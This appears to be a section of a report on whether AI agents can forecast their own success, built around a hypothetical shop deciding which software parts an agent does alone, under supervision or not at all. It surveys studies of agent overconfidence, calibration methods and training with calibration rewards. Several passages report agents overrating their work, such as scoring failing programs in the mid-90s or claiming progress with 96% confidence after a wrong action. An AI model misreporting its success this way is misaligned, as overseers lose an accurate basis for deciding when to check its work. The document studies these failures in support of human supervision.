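The cut-offs also reveal how much a model dislikes losing. At the cut-off, accepting and declining must be equally attractive. If *w* is the model's current profit, *p* the cut-off and *u* the value it places on a given profit, then

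*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Suppose a model with no profit so far has a cut-off of 70%. If a profit of zero has value 0 and a profit of $1 has value 1, then by the equation a loss of $1 has a value of about −2.3. The model gives a loss more than twice the weight of an equal gain, while a risk-neutral agent would accept anything above 50%. All the models preferred more money to less and were averse to risk, so a small drop in a model's forecasts could sharply reduce the number of contracts it accepted.

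Decisions can be rational in this sense and still be poor. If a model forecasts an 85% chance of success on a contract, it should earn 70 cents on average by that forecast, so accepting is sensible even for a cautious model. But if its true chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average.

The experiment may make the models look more consistent than they are, because each model wrote its decision directly after its forecast. The instructions also told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, and this would raise the cut-off too. But these effects matter little for the shop, where the team applies the approval rule itself. If the agent's judgement is sound apart from its forecasts, correcting the forecasts should fix most of the problem.

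### Larger coding tasks

The shop's refund job is more like the tasks Kaddour and colleagues used, which were 100 chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro. That collection consists of changes to real software projects, and a solution alters an average of 107 lines in about four files. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each task, one agent attempted the work, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt.

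| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
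| Brier score before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

Taken at face value, all three models' forecasts, both before and after the work, had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Gemini's score of 0.77 is almost the same as its failure rate, as one would expect from an agent that forecasts near-certain success every time. With the shop's costs and the 97.5% threshold, Gemini would do nearly everything alone and lose about $780 per part, when a developer would have cost $80.

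The models overestimated their chances more often than they underestimated them. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for tasks that failed were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for tasks that succeeded were below 30%. A second opinion from another model would not have helped much, because the models usually agreed and were usually wrong when they did. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction before starting work on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

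The AUROC estimates are less certain than the finding of overconfidence. For forecasts made before the work, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. GPT had only 35 successes and Claude only 27, so the forecasts could be anywhere from little better than guessing to good enough to be useful for sorting parts.

All three models had higher AUROCs before the work than after it, even though they had more information afterwards. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one of their examples, a web browser needed a new dark-mode setting. The agent that had seen only the code estimated a 45% chance of success, because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The agent that reviewed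 the finished change thought the logic was sound and estimated 82%, but the change failed. If this explanation is right, an advance declaration loses little by coming before the work.

### Changing forecasts during the work

A team could also let the agent start and ask for another forecast partway through, when problems may be easier to see. Kaddour and colleagues had an agent read the record of the work when it was a quarter, half and three quarters complete, and estimate the chance of success at each point. The average estimate fell as the work went on, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

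These doubts barely helped predict failure, because the estimates fell about as much on tasks that later succeeded as on tasks that later failed. The two averages stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points). By the last check, Claude had gone from overconfident to underconfident without getting better at telling which tasks would fail. Gemini's AUROC did rise, from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had only 22 successes. If the shop's team called in a developer whenever the estimate dropped, it would interrupt tasks that were going to succeed about as often as tasks that were going to fail.

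Barkan and colleagues found that agents often became more overconfident as they worked. In their third experiment, agents attempted 499 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) for each. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers tested ten models, counting GPT 5.1 with and without reasoning separately. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

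As they worked, some models got better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning had significantly higher AUROCs after finishing than after their first call. The Sonnet models improved early but then became worse than at the start. Their confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, which separated these from the rest, and then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, which surprised the researchers.

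The two studies may disagree because they asked different agents. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which might take each finished step as progress. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in another agent's record, and long records of software work usually contain some. The models and tasks also differed, so neither study shows whether the shop's agent would become more or less confident as it works.

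Success is also hard to forecast in long research tasks, because an agent can abandon one line of enquiry for another. Its confidence halfway through may then concern an approach unrelated to its final answer. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examines three measures of confidence on three sets of difficult research questions: the confidence a model states, the probabilities it assigns to its own words, and the agreement between its repeated attempts. It concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in such tasks.

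### Asking an agent to look for bugs

An agent that checks finished work tends to look for reasons to approve it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewing agents to search for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one task, a library catalogue was missing an identifier from its search results, and the change meant to add it failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance. The reviewer searching for bugs gave it 25%, after following the data further and noticing that a later step would still leave the identifier out.

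On average, searching for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lower estimates are not necessarily more informative. If a reviewer takes 12 points off every estimate, an overconfident agent will look better calibrated, but nobody learns which tasks will fail. The search adds information only if it lowers the estimates for failures more than those for successes. Kaddour and colleagues separated these effects by calculating, for each task, how far the estimate fell when the reviewer searched for bugs:

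| | Average drop on successes | Average drop on failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's forecasts simply became more pessimistic across all tasks. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, and their AUROCs rose, but with so few tasks the increases could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

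Platt scaling calibrated GPT's estimates better than the bug search did. It fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and outcomes, then uses the curve to convert each estimate into a probability. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the curve keeps the estimates in the same order and so leaves the AUROC at 0.58. Since the estimates only weakly separate successes from failures, a curve that fits the outcomes will move most of them close to the base rate of 35%. On a hundred new tasks, chance alone would be expected to produce an error larger than 0.01, so the method would probably do worse in practice.

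An agent can search for bugs only once the work is finished, but the search could still help when people supervise the work. The shop's reviewers could have a second agent look for faults in the refund calculation before they read it themselves.

### Newer models

Stronger models have since replaced all the ones Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues tested. The evidence on newer models is mixed, and much of it is about how confident they are after attempting a task, not before.

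In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web, using files and reasoning through several steps, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, with access to the full record of its attempt.

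Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. A model can therefore get better at estimating how often it succeeds without getting better at predicting which tasks it will complete. A team that saw only the calibration results might loosen supervision too much, because the agent would estimate its average success rate correctly but still flag the wrong tasks.

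Progress can also start from a low level, as it did on the airline tasks, where all the models were overconfident. Setting aside the lowest-confidence answers made the remaining ones modestly more accurate for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but not for the other models.

Wrong answer keys can also make an agent seem overconfident. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as incorrect solutions and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, calibration improved markedly, because agents were no longer marked wrong on correct work they were confident about. The shop would have the same problem if its reviewers rejected correct refund calculations.

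If an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task, even the best possible forecasts are unlikely to reach an AUROC close to 1. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with randomness turned down as far as the models allowed, and the same agent often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, and forecasts exactly that. No forecasts could be better, but their AUROC would be only 0.80, because some of the 80% tasks fail and some of the 20% tasks succeed.

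Some recent models underrate themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then scored their own work out of 100. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, and sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. But even Opus 5 overrated itself when it had to rebuild PHP, a widely used programming language. It and Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly and guessed a score of around 70, but their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

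Agents can also be too pessimistic about their own performance. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long tasks would take them, and most of the models' forecasts were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long they will need. In an earlier trial, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed about an hour and a half for almost every program, and neither could predict which programs would take longer. Opus's guesses still looked reasonable because it took 85 minutes on average, while GPT took 17.5 minutes and was wrong by a factor of four.

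In a further trial, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast their running times from the task description alone, then with documentation added, and then after exploring the program with tools. The extra information did not consistently reduce their errors, and it led Sol to forecast longer times. Forecasts of success might respond differently, but a longer look at the code won't necessarily give the shop's team a better declaration.

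*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models from the second half of 2026 forecast their own success. Eight models controlled a simulated person in 100 household tasks, ranging from simple movements such as waving to chores with several stages. Before starting a task, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that its list would be exactly right.

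| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

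The forecasts were still far too optimistic, but the AUROCs were much higher than those for the larger coding tasks, probably in part because the household tasks differ so much in difficulty. It is easy to predict that waving is more likely to succeed than a chore with several stages. The calibration errors may also overstate how badly the agents forecast. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered with the agent in ways it could hardly have foreseen, for example by making it drop what it was holding.

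The correction is similar to Platt scaling. Yang and colleagues tested it on tasks they had not used to fit the curve, so the improvement is more believable than the 0.01 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But a low calibration error can mean little. When Yang and colleagues corrected Gemini's judgements about whether each action had made progress, all the probabilities ended up in the same group and the error fell to 0.0003, but Gemini was no better at telling its correct judgements from its incorrect ones.

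The AUROC was higher after the work than before it for five of the eight models and lower for three. This is some evidence against a general rule that agents can better tell their successes from their failures before they start.

When agents wrongly reported progress, they became more confident of final success, though the increase was smaller than after real progress. One agent that had to wash its face and eat some bread picked up an aubergine, ate it, and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress. A coding agent could make the same mistake after passing a test that doesn't check what the task requires.

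No one appears to have published a measurement yet of how well models from the second half of 2026 forecast their success on coding tasks before starting. The household results suggest that overconfidence persists, but the shop can't use them to predict how well a current coding agent would rank the six parts.

### From whole tasks to parts

The coding studies asked for one forecast per task, but a declaration needs one for each part of a task. Overconfidence about a whole task can correspond to a much smaller error about each part. Suppose a job has six equally difficult, independent parts that must all work. If an agent completes 35% of such jobs, as GPT-5.2-Codex did with its tasks, it completes about 84% of the parts (the sixth root of 0.35). If it forecasts 70% for the whole job, that implies a forecast of about 94% for each part. Its forecast is therefore 35 points too high for the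 job but only about 10 points too high for each part.

Whether those 10 points matter depends on the thresholds. With the shop's cost-based thresholds of 97.5% and 70%, the team would supervise a part at either 84% or 94%. With its original 90% cut-off for working alone, it would let the agent do all six parts unsupervised, and the job would succeed only about a third of the time.

Ranking the parts of one job may be harder than ranking separate tasks. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from different software projects, while the shop's parts share the same code and perhaps the same misunderstandings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* makes the related point that pooled scores reflect both real foresight and differences in difficulty between tasks. For the shop, the forecasts are most useful if they separate parts that look equally hard to the team, such as the refund calculation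 and the payment connection.

The household forecasts by Yang and colleagues come closest to a declaration, because the agents had to say which requirements they would meet. But they gave a single probability for each whole list. For the shop, the agent would list the five parts it gave at least a 60% chance of success and leave out the currency rules. If its forecasts were accurate and the parts independent, the list would have about a 22% chance of being exactly right (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.70, where the last figure is the chance of failing at the currency rules). The team couldn't tell from that number whether to worry about the order form or the payment connection. To find out how far to trust the forecasts for separate parts, the team would have to ask for them and compare them with the results.

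## Asking for the forecast and correcting it with outside records

To forecast its success at a part, an agent has to see the materials without starting the work. The shop's team gives the agent read-only access to the code, the old refund records and the payment company's documentation. For each part, the team asks the agent what is most likely to make it fail, how likely it is to succeed, and what new information would change that probability. A rule outside the agent then turns each probability into a label, using the shop's cost-based thresholds of 97.5% for working alone and 70% for working under supervision.

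The question about failure comes before the request for a number because it may make the number less optimistic. In trials by Kaddour and colleagues, agents told to look for bugs were less overconfident, though they were reviewing finished work.

### Leaving the label to a rule

The agent could choose its own labels, but language models seem bad at adjusting their decisions to the penalty for a mistake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers and the model decides whether to answer or abstain. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 9% if the penalty is 0.1 points, but only above 99% if the penalty is 100 points. The models' decisions did not change significantly across that range. Their stated confidence didn't either, but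 it shouldn't have, because a penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right. At high penalties, the models lost much more than they would have if a fixed rule had used the same confidence scores to decide when to answer.

Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about contracts followed from their forecasts. But every contract paid or cost $1, so the models never had to adjust their decisions to different stakes.

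Stated confidence may also partly reflect how ready a model is to go ahead. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. They then saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings were more closely related to this choice than to whether the answer was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is more encouraging about the link between confidence and action. It includes a test in which models had to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. The two results are compatible, since a model can act on misplaced confidence. All three studies test question answering, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Still, the team gains little by relying on the agent to apply a threshold,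 since one line of code can do it.

### A sample form

The form for the payment connection might look like this:

| Field | Filled in by | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part | team | Connect the shop to the payment company's refund service |
| Success | team | A test refund for one item arrives with the right amount, and a reviewer finds nothing to correct |
| Materials read | agent | Refund code and the service's documentation; no access to its test account |
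| Likeliest cause of failure | agent | The service may refuse a second refund on the same order |
| Forecast | agent | 70% |
| What would change the forecast | agent | Trying a second refund in the test account: 85% if the service accepts it, 40% if not |
| Similar past parts | team | Three connections to other services, of which two succeeded |
| Corrected forecast | team | 70% |
| Label | rule | supervised |

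The team first fills in the part of the work and the definition of success, so that the agent can't redefine the work to make it easier. The list of materials shows what the forecast is based on. Here the agent knows how the service should behave but has not been able to try it.

The stated cause of failure should be specific enough to check. A reviewer can test whether the service refuses a second refund, but can't test "unexpected complications". If the part fails, the team can also compare the stated cause with the real one.

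The next answer lets us check the agent's arithmetic. The 70% forecast must be an average of 85% and 40%, weighted by how likely each result is, so its answers imply a two-in-three chance that the service accepts a second refund. If the agent had answered 90% and 75%, its 70% forecast could not be right, because both numbers are above 70%.

This answer can also save money. If the agent's figures are right, the payment connection costs $80 on average whether the team supervises the agent or hands the work to a developer. If somebody tries the second refund first, there is a two-thirds chance that the agent can do the part under supervision for $50 and a one-third chance that a developer does it for $80. The average is then $60, so the trial is worthwhile if it costs less than $20.

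The similar past parts come from the team's own records, and so does the correction.

### Correcting the forecasts

Suppose the shop adds a seventh part, an email that tells customers which items it has refunded, and the agent forecasts a 98% chance of success. That is just above the threshold, so the agent would write the email alone. But the agent has forecast 98% for 200 earlier parts, and only 170 of them succeeded. The team should therefore read 98% as 85%, so the agent would write the email under supervision.

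Binning extends this to all forecasts. The team sorts past forecasts into groups, such as 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%, and replaces each new forecast with its group's past success rate. The method is easy to explain, but each group needs its own data, and two nearly identical forecasts on either side of a boundary can get quite different corrections.

Platt scaling instead fits one curve to all the past outcomes. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, use this form:

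log-odds of the corrected forecast = *a* × (log-odds of the original forecast) + *c*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the fitting procedure chooses the *a* and *c* that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, the forecasts stay as they are. A smaller *a* pulls them closer together, and *c* moves them all up or down. Suppose the shop's records give *a* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.57. A forecast of 98% has log-odds of 3.89, which becomes 0.3 × 3.89 + 0.57 = 1.74, or 85%. The whole declaration becomes:

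| Part | Agent's forecast | Corrected forecast | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund email | 98% | 85% | supervised |
| Order form | 97% | 83% | supervised |
| Tests for existing code | 95% | 81% | supervised |
| Refund calculation | 80% | 73% | supervised |
| Payment connection | 70% | 70% | supervised |
| Old refund records | 60% | 67% | handed over |
| Foreign currencies | 30% | 58% | handed over |

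The correction changes only the email's label, and the payment connection is still very close to the threshold. Under the shop's original 90% cut-off, the order form and the tests would also have moved from alone to supervised. The correction raises the lowest forecasts, but it is least reliable there because the team gives most of those parts to people and rarely finds out how the agent would have done.

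The more precise the correction has to be, the more data the team needs. With 170 successes in 200 parts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 79% to 89%, and the email needs supervision anywhere in that range. With 17 successes in 20, the interval would be 64% to 95%, and the team couldn't tell whether to supervise the part or hand it over. Estimating a group's success rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 50 outcomes if the rate is near 85% and around 100 if it is near 50%, so binning with five groups takes several hundred outcomes.

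Platt scaling needs fewer records because it estimates only two numbers. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each number, which here means 20 failures. An agent that fails 15% of the time would produce that many in about 130 parts. The forecasts also have to vary, because no curve can be fitted if the agent forecasts 99% every time.

Mammen and colleagues' results also suggest that more data improves calibration. They fitted several confidence scores to the outcomes of 200 command-line tasks, about 1,000 database tasks and about 1,000 Python tasks, and tested each score on tasks left out of the fit. The average calibration error was 0.07 for command-line tasks, 0.04 for database tasks and 0.03 for Python tasks, but the three sets of tasks also differed in ways other than size.

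Neither method helps the agent tell which parts will fail. Platt scaling never reverses the order of two forecasts in the version Mammen and colleagues use, where *a* can't be negative. Binning removes distinctions within a group by giving all its parts the same number. Binning can reverse the order of two groups if the one with lower forecasts has succeeded more often, but in small groups that is likely to be chance. A better ranking requires information that the forecasts don't contain.

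### Records available before the work

One source of such information is how often agents succeed at each type of task. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, calls these records capability profiles and builds them from Chatbot Arena, a collection of prompts with people's judgements of which of two models answered better. Gu grouped the prompts by meaning into 30 task types and calculated each model's win rate for each type. Gu treats frequent ties as a sign that a type of task needs extra care.

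Gu's proposed system assigns each request a type, shows it to the user, and lets the user correct it. The system then picks the model with the highest win rate for that type. If the tie rate is above a threshold, it adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model to check the work. The type, win rate, and tie rate are all available before the work starts.

The evidence that profiles help is thin. Adding task types to a statistical model raised its accuracy at predicting the result of a comparison between two models from 54.1% to 54.8%. In a separate test of predicting a prompt's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10, adding them lowered the mean squared error from 2.567 to 2.463. The comparison test may understate what profiles can do. Gu's statistical model adds separate contributions for the two competing models and the task type, so it cannot represent one model being better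 than another at a particular type of task, which is what a profile records. A more serious problem for declarations is that people can prefer a wrong answer, and two excellent answers can tie.

Task type matters much more in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which is in effect a reliability map measured from outside. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without human intervention between 1 August and 18 October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing model-serving code, which runs trained models for users. By the shop's thresholds, an agent would monitor training runs under supervision and leave the serving code to a person.

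A team could sort tasks fairly well using these two numbers alone. If half of its tasks were of each type, and the team forecast each task using the success rate for its type, the AUROC would be 0.77. The agents' own advance forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' coding trials reached only 0.53 to 0.64. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those coding tasks were much more alike, but a team that has a record of success rates by task type should use it before asking the agent anything.

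A success rate also depends on which tasks get into the record. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Any record built this way may leave out vague tasks, which are probably harder. OpenAI has since updated its methods. In the 2026 report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A team that keeps its own record should therefore note whether anybody helped, or it may mistake success under supervision for success alone.

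Records also go out of date. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March and 46% in October. Some of the increase may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Either way, a team still using the March figure in October would have underestimated the success rate by half. A correction curve goes out of date too, so the team should refit it when the agent's underlying model changes.

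### Evidence from the work itself

Other methods work only after the agent has started the task. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a critic that estimates, before each action, the probability that the action will advance the task. After the attempt, a language model labels each action as productive or unproductive by a majority of five votes. The system stores each action with its context, result, label and the critic's estimate. Before the next estimate, it gives the critic the two most similar productive actions and the two most similar unproductive ones.

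Zeng and colleagues compared this method with six others on four sets of web, phone and command-line tasks, using three different models. It had the best or joint-best calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of task set and model. On recorded web tasks with GPT-5.4, the calibration error was 0.176 with the bank of past actions and 0.318 without it. The AUROC also rose, from 0.672 to 0.704, because past cases can give the critic new information about the action it is assessing. Including failures in the bank was important, as the calibration error was 0.241 when the critic received only productive examples.

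The bank starts empty, so it has no advantage at first, but the gap in calibration error grew to 0.142 over 150 tasks. Even with better estimates, most tasks still failed. In a simulation with the recorded web tasks, a perfect reviewer corrected the three actions with the lowest estimates in each task, which raised the share of successful tasks from 2.1% to 23.7%. Choosing the actions by a model's plainly stated confidence gave 22.8%, and a reviewer who knew where the errors were would have reached 34.9%.

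The critic judges a specific action in a specific situation, so it can't fill in a declaration before the work begins. But a team asking for forecasts could borrow the idea by showing the agent a few similar parts of past work, including failures, along with the forecasts it gave at the time. Zeng and colleagues did not test this, and what works for single actions may not work for whole parts.

Mammen and colleagues predict success from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Their action probe averages the activations from the end of each action over the whole attempt, then applies a simple statistical model to the average. On the command-line, database and Python tasks, with three small open models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a score based on the probabilities the models gave their own words. A second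 method, which tracks how the activations change during the attempt, beat the probe in one of the nine combinations of model and task.

These figures show that the probe can often recognise a failure before anyone checks the result. Because they come from complete attempts, they don't show how early in an attempt it could do so. Running the probe after every action would take almost no time, but the shop would need a few hundred attempts with known outcomes to train it. The shop would also need access to the model's activations, which companies selling agents generally don't provide.

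### What the agent's own forecast adds

A record organized by task type gives the same estimate for every part of a job that falls under the same type, so the agent's forecast is useful only if it distinguishes between those parts.

Suppose the agent completes 80% of the shop's price and refund calculations. Using the record alone, the team would supervise all of them, at an expected cost of $60 each. If the agent could correctly sort them into one half with a 95% chance of success and another with a 65% chance, the team would supervise the safer half for $30 each and hand over the rest for $80 each, an average of $55. If the chances were 99% and 61%, the agent could do the safer half alone, and the average would fall to $45. But sorting them into 85% and 75% would save nothing, because the team would still supervise both halves.

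The team can test whether the forecasts add anything to the record by giving each task type its own *c* in the Platt formula. If *a* then comes out close to zero, the forecasts add little, and the team can stop asking for them. If *a* is clearly positive, the formula combines the forecasts with the record. It can also improve the ranking across types, which a single curve cannot do. If an agent forecast 90% for both monitoring a training run and writing serving code, the separate values of *c* would correct the two forecasts to different numbers. Each type adds another number to estimate, so a team with little data should use a few broad types.

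For a new kind of task, the agent's forecast may be the only available number specific to the part. It is harder to correct, because the curve comes from other kinds of work, and Kadavath and colleagues found that forecasts trained on trivia transferred poorly to unfamiliar questions. New kinds of task can also be hard to recognize. A system that matches tasks by their wording may group a refund in yen with ordinary refunds. If the agent names a most likely cause of failure that none of the past parts involved, such as rounding in a currency without cents, the team should treat the part as new.

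The team can then count the corrected forecast as a small number of past outcomes and let real ones outweigh it as they accumulate. Suppose it counts the 70% for the payment connection as ten outcomes, seven of them successes. After five real successes at similar connections, the estimate would be 12/15, or 80%, and after five failures it would be 7/15, or 47%. The number of outcomes to count should depend on how accurate the agent's forecasts have been on earlier new tasks. At ten outcomes, the agent would need 110 successes in a row to reach the 97.5% threshold for working alone. If an uncaught failure cost $100 instead of $1,000, the threshold would be 75%, and two successes would be enough.

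## Training agents to forecast their own success

Correcting an agent's forecasts with a curve leaves them in the same order, so it can't make the agent better at telling which parts will fail, but training might. A developer who can change the model itself can have the agent attempt many tasks and reward it for forecasts that match the results. The shop would normally leave this to the company that supplies its agent, but the company's training method affects which forecasts the shop can trust.

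### How attempts become labels

The developer needs practice tasks with an automatic check. Suppose one of them is to convert a file of old refund records. The agent attempts it six times and states a forecast *c* before each attempt. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the conversion passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecast earns a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². This is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Say the agent forecasts 90% three times and 30% three times, and succeeds once in each set of three:

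| Forecast | Reward after a success | Reward after a failure | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the group average, which is 0.62 here. It then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The lucky success with a 90% forecast also scores above average, but the two failures outweigh it, so the agent shifts towards forecasting 30%. Over many attempts, the forecast with the highest average reward is the agent's true success rate, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

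Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a version for single answers, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses what could be wrong and states its confidence. It earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They then tested it on complete questions of the same kind and on six other question sets:

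| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarding only correct answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate, but its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. That reward doesn't penalize wild guesses or high confidence in them. With RLCR, which also rewards calibration, accuracy was less than a percentage point lower and the forecasts were much better, though calibration error was still large on unfamiliar question sets.

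Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without any such analysis. The shop's form, which asks for the most likely cause of failure, may therefore do little to make the forecast more accurate if the agent hasn't had this kind of training.

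RLCR models state their confidence after answering, which is too late for a declaration. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead have the model forecast its success before it works on the problem, using about ten tokens (short pieces of text). They score the forecast against the success rate across a group of attempts rather than the outcome of one, so a lucky success no longer rewards a forecast of 90%. Each group consists of new attempts, so the target changes as the model improves. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues' target, the share of correct answers among 30 samples, would become outdated if the model kept learning.

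Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. Its AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.71 on mathematics and from 0.57 to 0.72 on short programming problems. But each of these problems needs only one answer. An agent working on the payment connection takes dozens of actions, most of which nobody can judge until the whole connection passes or fails.

### Training an agent that acts in steps

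In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara has the agent state, with each action, the probability that its attempt will succeed. Each forecast gets the outcome of the whole attempt as its label, so every forecast in a failed attempt is labeled 0, however sensible the individual actions were. Each forecast earns the Brier reward, plus a small reward for using the right format. Some versions add another reward for staying away from 0% and 100%, or for differing from the group's average forecast. The agent also gets credit for success itself, measured against the group's average.

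Hathidara used three simulated environments. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, TextWorld has text adventure games, and WebShop is an imitation shopping site. The main model was again the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

In the first experiments, the agent trained on recordings. It read the start of an old attempt, proposed the next action and a forecast, and earned a reward according to how the recorded attempt had ended. On recordings that it had not trained on, its forecasts became much better at separating steps from successful and failed attempts:

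| AUROC | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, adjusted for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

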